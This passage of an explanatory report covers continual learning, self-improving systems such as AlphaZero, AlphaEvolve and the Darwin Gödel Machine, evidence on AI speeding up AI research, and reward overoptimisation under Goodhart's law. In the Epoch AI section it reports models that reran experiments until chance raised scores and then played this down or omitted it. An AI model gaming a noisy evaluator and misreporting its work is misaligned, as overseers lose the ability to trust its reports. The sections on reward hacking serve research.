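If the total movement grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss from not knowing the best answer shrinks to zero. But if the best answer keeps moving by 0.1 per step, the bound on that average loss never falls below about 1.4. The right step size also depends on the total movement, which nobody knows in advance, so later algorithms run several copies with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have performed better. A more serious limit is that the proof needs a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single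 bowl. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the bound doesn't cover the large models in this report's other examples.

### Deciding whether to update

A rise in errors can also come from broken data. If a software fault blanks the shop's address field, the forecasts get worse, but the relation between addresses and delivery times hasn't changed. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that adapting to corrupted data is a mistake, and that a detector that monitors only the error rate can't always distinguish corruption from real drift.

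Their proposed system, RAR, therefore has three responses: retrain, alert a person, or roll back to the previous model. It retrains only when a detector signals drift, enough right answers have arrived and the current model has measurably worsened. Sadeghian and colleagues expected RAR to beat simpler policies everywhere, but it did not in tests on 13 data streams. When retraining costs were low, policies that retrained frequently tended to do better. At higher costs, RAR beat retraining on every alarm, retraining on a schedule and never retraining on four of the streams, each within a limited range of costs. Even on the stream built around corrupted data, where rolling back should have helped most, the retraining policies did better. The experiments weighted every wrong prediction equally, though, so caution might be worth more where one kind of mistake is far worse than another.

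*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes and the model's expected future performance. In a simple version of this tradeoff, a model makes g more errors each day than the day before, and retraining costs as much as C errors. Retraining every n days then costs about C/n + gn/2 per day, which is lowest at n = √(2C/g). If g = 10, that means retraining every ten days when C = 500 and every day when C = 5. The value of g is hard to estimate because it describes future drift.

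Factory operators sometimes know in advance that conditions will change. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), a program checks each plant's models once a week and retrains them if performance has dropped, if someone has replaced or serviced equipment, or if enough new data have accumulated. The program compares several candidate models on past data each time, and the type that performs best can change with the seasons.

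Updating a model on new data often helps, but not enough. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on vehicle repair times from 2013 to 2020. Updating it on the first four months of 2021 raised its accuracy on the next four months from 19.55% to 34.08%. The updated model was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the paper concludes that cautious updates, with a small step size, are insufficient for shifts like this in the data.

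### Where a change can be stored

A system that adapts has to store the change somewhere. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes three places. The first is the *context*, the text that a language model can read during one session. A user who asks for metric units gets them until the session ends. The second is an external store that outlasts the session, such as a database or the notes that ChatGPT keeps on its users. The third is the system's parameters.

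| | Context | External store | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long a change lasts | Until the session ends | Across sessions, until someone or something deletes it | Across sessions, until later training overwrites it |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, it is mostly text | Usually, as notes or database entries | No, it is spread over a great many numbers |
| How to undo it | Start a new session | Delete or correct the entry | Restore an old checkpoint, which also removes everything useful learned since |
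| A typical failure | Accuracy falls when the context gets very long | Old entries influence what the system looks up, and so reinforce themselves | Learning one task damages another |

A person can read a stored note without knowing what a model will do with it. Deleting the note may not remove all its effects, because the system may have based other notes on it. Still, someone who finds a false entry in a database can correct that entry alone, and nobody can reliably do this with a false belief in a model's parameters.

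*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant that answers maintenance questions on a production line at the engineering company Bosch. The assistant looks up answers in an external store that grows with users' feedback. The store is a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts about past faults. By April 2026 the assistant had answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong, or 3.75% of all its answers. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag. The system also records questions that match nothing in the graph, so the plant can see which knowledge is missing.

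*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar approach to *soft sensors*, models that estimate quantities a plant can't measure continuously. Engineers validate these models before use and prefer not to alter them, so a separate layer reads shift logs and maintenance records and applies a limited correction to the model's output. When the records are unclear or the signals conflict, the layer shrinks the correction or leaves the model's estimate unchanged.

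A system can also retrain only a small part of a model. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail and refits only its readout, the part that turns its internal signals into a prediction. The refitted monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites and, on recorded runs of real robots, for every control model tested. In the main simulated test, however, the 95% interval for the gain reached zero, so that test does not rule out that refitting made no difference.

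### Why networks forget

Training a neural network on a new task can make it much worse at tasks it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023), in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance*, attribute it mainly to changes in the network's weights. Gradient descent changes any weight if doing so lowers the current loss, including weights that other predictions rely on.

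The shop's forecast can illustrate this with two parameters. Let u be the base delivery time for any parcel and v the extra time for an island. At first u is 2 days and v is 4, so the forecast is 2 days for the city and 6 for the islands. Then city deliveries slow to 5 days, while island deliveries, which use another carrier, still take 6. For a month, all the orders come from the city. Training on them raises u to 5 but leaves v at 4, because city forecasts don't use v. The island forecast therefore rises to 9 days. Setting u to 5 and v to 1 would fit both routes, but the city orders provide no evidence that v should change.

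One of several remedies is *replay*, which mixes stored old examples into the new data. When the mix includes some island deliveries, the three-day error adds to the loss, and training lowers v to 1.

Another approach penalises changes to the parameters. If the penalty (u − 2)² + (v − 4)² is added to the loss (u − 5)², u settles at 3.5, v stays at 4, and both forecasts are off by a day and a half. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a well-known method from 2017, makes the penalty larger for parameters that matter more to the old task. Here u and v matter equally to the island forecast, so the method leads to the same compromise. The penalty treats each parameter separately, so it does not account for how lowering v would make up for raising u.

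*Gradient projection* looks for that kind of combination by allowing only changes that leave the old outputs as they were. To keep u + v at 6, any increase in u must come with an equal decrease in v, which leads straight to 5 and 1.

All these remedies assume that the old answers are still right. Suppose the islands had the same carrier after all and their parcels now take nine days. Training on city orders alone would then have produced the correct island forecast without any new island data, and replaying old records would pull the forecast back toward six days. Nothing in a stored record shows whether it is still accurate. Protection against forgetting therefore hinders adaptation whenever the correct answers for the old cases have changed too.

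Retraining from scratch on all the old and new data avoids forgetting in the simple example and is a common solution in practice. Hurtado and colleagues note that it becomes infeasible when the data grow exponentially.

### Forgetting in driving software

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in *planners*, the models that choose a self-driving car's path. They treated two planners as already in service and trained them further on recorded drives, one group of traffic situations at a time. They then scored the planners on simulated drives, where higher scores are better. Some updates changed all the parameters, while others changed only *adapters*, small modules added to a model whose original parameters stay frozen.

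| Version | Score of PlanTF | Score of Diffusion Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any update | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All parameters updated | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

The adapters of Diffusion Planner make up 0.61% of its parameters, yet training only the adapters did more damage than training all the parameters. The updated planner failed 28 of the 48 test situations that the original had passed. With replay, which stored 512 examples per completed group, it failed one. The order of the groups also mattered, and in reverse order the adapters alone ended at 0.776.

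Replay prevented most of the harm, but none of the main updating methods measurably improved either planner over the version in service. Forgetting wasn't the main cause of PlanTF's loss, because on average the loss was already there when the planner had just finished learning each group. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the lost score but didn't raise it above the original. Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates from existing recordings, so the results may differ for a company that collects new drives to fix known weaknesses. Still, the results suggest that a developer should compare each update with the version in service, not only with the previous update.

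### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. Many networks consist of units that compute a number and output it if it is positive, and output zero otherwise. If such a unit computes x − 2 and x always lies between 0 and 1, it outputs zero for every example. The slope of the loss with respect to its parameters is then also zero, so gradient descent never changes them. Other units may come to duplicate each other, or weights may grow so large that ordinary steps hardly affect what the network does.

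The classic demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets a small share of the least-used units to random values. In a 2025 follow-up, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues compared resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step standard in large language models. In larger networks without that step, the two methods worked equally well.

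Resetting units and replaying old data address opposite problems. A system meant to learn for years may need both, but resetting a rarely used unit could remove a skill needed only once a year.

### Language models that update themselves

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a language model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. Without access to the passage, the model then answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model learned from more passages one after another, its answers about earlier ones got worse.

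Some newer systems store what they learn at more than one level. *Sports Agent* (2026) answers questions about sports data with two models, one that plans the work and one that writes database queries. A shared component analyses failures during use and determines where to make the fix. If the planning went wrong, the system revises the planner's written instructions without changing its parameters. If the query model persistently lacks an ability, the system trains it on data that targets that ability.

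In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), an agent manages a model's further training. In each round, it chooses what data to generate, how to train and which tests to run. A separate program carries out the plan on a computing cluster, unattended for days. Before the next round can start from a checkpoint, the program checks that the file is complete and uncorrupted and that the model produces well-formed text. A model that had lost an old skill could still pass these checks.

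Released products mostly adapt through context and external memory. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that both were widely used, while updating a general-purpose model's parameters in response to use was still under active research. One obstacle to such updates, according to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (given in 2025 and again in 2026), is that many alignment methods, including training on human feedback, assume a single base model that stays the same.

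Cursor's Composer comes closest to an exception because its parameters do change in response to use, but all its users share the same version. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Cursor was exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or types of work.

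## Loops that make their own training material

Yandex's song recommender and Composer learn from what people do, so the supply of clicks, skips and replies limits how much they can learn. Other systems generate their own attempts, a program scores them, and the scores guide the next round. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a day, and the rules determine the winner of each.

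The *evaluator* is the test, program or judge that scores the candidates a loop produces. Without an evaluator, a model that trains on its own text gets no information about which sentences were good, and it can get worse. AlphaZero (2017), AlphaEvolve (2025) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) all have an evaluator, but they differ in what they change.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
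| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | Moves in games against itself | Programs that a language model rewrites | The agent's own code |
| What scores it | The rules of the game | A scoring program, usually the user's | Coding tasks with automatic tests |
| What the loop keeps | One network, updated continually | Correct programs with high scores, and some variety | Every version that can still edit code |
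| What people supplied | Rules, network design, search method | Problem statement, first program, evaluator, language models | First agent, language models, tasks, rule for choosing parents |

### Self-play

*Self-play* means learning from games against oneself. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the classic case. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, with no knowledge of any game except the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

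Before each move, the program searches. It tries 800 continuations and spends more of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions. It then picks a move, and the game continues to the end. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss for the positions that came up:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Here z is the actual result and v is the forecast, while π(a) is the share of tries that the search gave to move a and p(a) is the network's probability for it. (The full loss has another term, which keeps the parameters small.)

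Suppose the network gives moves A and B 50% each. The search finds that A leads to bad positions and uses 600 of its 800 tries on B. The second term is lowest when the network gives B 75%, so training raises B's probability towards 75%. If the program goes on to win, the first term also pulls the forecast for the position towards +1. The next search starts from better guesses, so the same 800 tries accomplish more.

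Playing against itself also gives the program an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and couldn't tell from the results which moves were better than others. Against an equal, the program wins some games and loses others, and its opponent improves whenever it does.

AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. It played about 44 million chess games against itself, then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out that although the same design learned all three games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

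### Searching over programs

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main components: a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator that scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle in more detail. The system samples earlier programs and prompts from a store, and the language model proposes changes to the code. The system then compiles the new programs, scores and ranks them, and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the store. It also keeps the programs varied, for instance in length, because a mediocre program with an unusual idea may lead to greater improvements than the current best one.

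The language model itself learns nothing during the search. The improvement accumulates in the store of programs.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, and applying it at two levels multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, reported a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A computer can check exactly whether such a method is correct and count its multiplications, which makes it an excellent evaluator.

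The approach doesn't seem to depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

People don't choose the individual edits in such a search, but they can still have a lot of work to do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the rewards until the search led to valid solutions.

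### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a program, so it can edit its own code. In theory, the safest way to do this is Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The first agent was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines logs of its test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 in one of the two experiments. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

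The selection rule favours high scorers that have few children. In a simplified version, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has seven children gets 0.05, while one that solves 30% and has one child gets 0.15, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to become the next parent. Weaker agents can lead to better ones later. In one run, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents.

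After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts and having a model choose between them.

In the Polyglot experiment, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, more than seven points above its score on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both. Picking the highest scorer out of dozens favours agents that were lucky on those tasks, so a fair estimate needs tasks that weren't used to choose the agent.

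Some of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same new model. The agent developed on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points that could be partly luck.

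To test whether self-editing mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the edits. It improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off, so the edited agents in the original system had probably become better at editing as well as at the tasks. The loop never changed the language models' parameters, and the agents could not alter the archive or the selection rule. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

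### Can a loop outgrow its evaluator?

In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Cambridge, Alex Iacob, a doctoral student there, argues that the test used to score an agent limits how far the agent can improve itself. When two candidates get the same score, the loop has no basis for selecting the better one. Once the best candidates have made every improvement the test can detect, further changes are guesswork.

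A test can stop distinguishing between candidates long before any of them gets a perfect score. On 50 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a typical error of 7 percentage points in its measured score, and on 200 tasks the error is still 3.5 points. A one-point improvement will usually be too small to detect on either test. A test can also reward the wrong thing, which agents can learn to exploit.

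An evaluator only has to recognise success, which can be far easier than doing the task. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and contain no strategy, yet AlphaZero learned to play better than any human using only the results of games scored by those rules. The result of a chess game also measures exactly what people care about, because winning is the whole goal.

The rules alone would not have been enough if AlphaZero had trained only against a weak, fixed program. It would soon have won every game, and with the same score each time, learning would have stalled. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player. This improvement can continue only until play is perfect. Two perfect players would get the same result every time, as they would in checkers, which is already solved.

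Other limits can matter before the evaluator does. The Darwin Gödel Machine finished with half of its SWE-bench tasks unsolved, so the test could still have measured further improvement. Zhang and colleagues regard the underlying language model as a separate limit.

Research is a much harder case than chess because a program can measure whether a new training method raises a score, but not whether a question was worth asking or a result means what its author thinks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI researchers cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that agents' progress on these is weak evidence of how well they can do the rest of research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original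 researchers rejected both results. Such expert verdicts are useful feedback, but they are too slow and expensive for a loop that needs thousands of them.

### Evaluators that change along with the agent

The Cambridge group's remedy is to improve the evaluator too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends the self-editing approach by keeping both agents that do a task and agents that judge the work in the archive.

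If the judge and the work it scores both changed at once, scores would be meaningless, because a rise could come from better work or a more lenient judge. The system therefore divides the search into *epochs*, each with one fixed judge that scores all the work. Meanwhile, it tests rival judges on examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. If a rival does better than the current judge on these examples, the system replaces the judge at the end of the epoch. It then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, and re-scores old candidates only when the search returns to them.

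The system defines "better record" cautiously, so a short lucky streak isn't enough. It scores S successes and F failures by the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), the same kind of curve that Roblox's thumbnail picker draws from. A perfect record over n trials scores 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is 47% for three trials and 91% for thirty.

Replacement can still make the judge slightly worse. If every measured score is within η of the true one, the new judge's true score is at least its measured score minus η. Its measured score is at least as high as the old judge's, which in turn is at least the old judge's true score minus η. Hence

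$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

With errors of up to 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse on the known examples.

The clearest gains came in coding, where the judge was a code reviewer whose assessments supplemented existing automatic tests. The new system's best coder passed 82.1% of tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. Without the improved software around it, the model passed 68.8%. The fixed-evaluator search had stopped finding better coders, while the new system kept improving. Part of the reason may be that coding and reviewing need similar tools, as 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both roles used.

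No automatic test exists for writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the new system's papers, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. But the reviewers disagreed sharply about the same writer, with one accepting 5% of its papers and another 86%. No human reviewed any of the papers. The results show that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against, but not whether the science improved.

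Results on mathematical proofs were mixed. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07, each with a standard error of about 0.4. But the human-designed prover earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs compared with 48.3%.

Iacob and colleagues also found that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. They countered this by collecting AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, though it was less accurate than the lenient reviewer. Equal rates are the right target only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

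The fixed set of known examples limits how far this method can go, because the loop can score a judge only by its agreement with decisions people have already made. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark may cap the quality of judges, and the collection of wrongly accepted papers is their attempt to exceed that limit. According to the Cambridge announcement, the work is preliminary and longer searches are needed to find out how far it scales.

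### When the gains level off

Whether a self-improving loop runs out of steam depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Let the first cycle gain g, and let every later cycle gain r times as much as its predecessor. The total is

$$S = g + rg + r^2g + \dots$$

If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, the gains after the first add up to r times the total S, so S = g + rS. When r is below 1, this gives S = g/(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the total never exceeds five times the first gain, however long the loop runs. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

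| Ratio r | After 5 cycles | After 10 | After 20 | Eventual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 3.36 g | 4.46 g | 4.94 g | 5 g |
| 0.95 | 4.52 g | 8.03 g | 12.83 g | 20 g |
| 1 | 5 g | 10 g | 20 g | No ceiling |
| 1.1 | 6.11 g | 15.94 g | 57.27 g | No ceiling |

If each gain is 0.95 times the one before, a loop's total gain will level off at 20 times the first gain, whereas with a ratio of 1 it will grow without limit. After five cycles, the two totals differ by only about 10%, and noise in the measurements could easily hide the difference. Real ratios also change over time. With gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the ratio rises towards 1, and the total grows without limit even though each gain is smaller than the last.

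A percentage score can't show unlimited growth, because it can't exceed 100%. It makes more sense to look for such growth in quantities like computing efficiency, where a large gain in one part of the loop can still produce a much smaller gain overall. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve made one component of the software for training Gemini, Google's family of AI models, 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, because most of the training time was spent on other components.

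### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. People still direct this work, so it isn't a self-sustaining loop, but better models can help people build better models faster. Evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval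 of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule out that reading.

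METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This figure matters most for the loop and is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If more computing power and better methods each contributed half of the old pace, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling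 that rate takes nine times the labour. Her full range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first, which brings it close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The square root is an assumption, and a different one would change the answer considerably.

A doubled pace is consistent with different values of the ratio r. Suppose AI's first contribution raised the pace of progress by 20%, and each later round added 0.8 times as much as the round before. The pace would level off at twice the original. With a ratio of 1, it would double after five rounds and keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, consider the data in this debate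 less reliable than most people realise and want experiments to settle it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its own index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

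These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. AI could contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. But he gave no measurement to support his remark, so it is weaker evidence than the index.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do the research alone. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a way of further training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

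Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports played this down or left it out. Because the test's numerical evaluator was noisy, a person had to check the work to separate luck from progress. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

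Epoch AI's result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because Epoch AI measured what models could do without people on one research problem, while METR measured the pace of a company where people and models work together. If AI did nine-tenths of every project instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, projects would finish ten times as fast, though AI alone would finish none. METR and Google DeepMind studied similar quantities at different companies, which may differ in how they use AI and build their indexes.

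METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, the ones developers can most easily build evaluators for. Models may therefore be improving more slowly at work that is hard to score.

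## Proxies: what repeated optimisation does to a measure

In most learning loops, the update procedure needs a score even when the work is hard to score, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. Cursor wants Composer to write useful code, so it measures things like whether users keep the edits. Yandex wants people to enjoy the music, so it counts skips and likes.

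Some proxies have little to do with the goal from the start, while others follow it closely in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a training procedure starts searching for high scores. *Goodhart's law* describes this loss of accuracy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

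In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad proxy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether its answers were correct. During training, the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7.2%.

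Missing answers account for the whole fall. The model had to end with a line saying yes or no, and the share of responses with such a line dropped from 90% to 10.9%. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the 256 tokens the model could write. Its responses therefore reached the limit before they got to the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Of the questions it still answered, it got 65.7% right, compared with 55.6% before, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

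The proxy's correlation with correctness stayed around zero during that training, so it was a poor choice regardless of how strongly it was optimised. A proxy that fails only when strongly optimised would correlate with correctness at the start. A proxy can also contain error without causing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output. It ranks the outputs exactly as a perfect measure would, so choosing the highest scorer does no harm.

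### Why the winner is worth less than its score

Suppose a loop generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score U, where

$$U = V + E$$

A candidate's score is U = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because the variances of independent quantities add. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's average score is 2.51 × √2 = 3.55.

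How much of that is real? For normal errors, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that here reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value averages 1.77. The other half of its score is luck.

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect measure |
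| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A noisier proxy exaggerates the gain more and makes the real gain smaller. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the top scorer among 100 candidates scores 7.93 but has a true value of 0.79. Lucky errors of this kind probably also inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on the tasks used in its search.

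In this model, however, true value keeps rising with the number of candidates, though more slowly than the score. When true performance falls, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

### When rare errors are enormous

The bell curve makes very large errors practically impossible. A score of 6 could come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, so high scorers tend to have high true values.

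Now suppose the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are uncommon but still occur fairly often. For example, an error above 10 might occur once in 1,000 candidates, one above 100 once in a million, and one above 1,000 once in a billion. A score of 100 could then come from a true value of 3 and an error of 97, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 100. The two errors are almost equally common, but a true value of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a true value of 0. Almost every candidate that scores 100 is therefore an ordinary one with a huge error. For high scores u, the average true value is roughly 4/u, which is 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. As the loop searches harder and the winning score rises, the winner's average true value therefore falls towards that of a candidate picked at random.

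Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved in general that if the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of candidates above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

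A return to the average wipes out the gain but doesn't make things worse. Optimisation does harm only when high scores go along with low true value, as when extra length pushes out the answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Heavier tails in the error move a system from the weak form towards the strong one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which the harm has no limit, and suggests that recommendation systems may produce heavy-tailed errors by changing the behaviour they predict.

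Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models for heavy-tailed errors. Scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though results for random strings of text were less clear. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so their reassuring result for light-tailed errors, which assumes independence, may not apply.

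### How far a learned reward can be pushed

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Having people rate hundreds of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the large model. They then selected answers that a proxy scored highly, or trained a language model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

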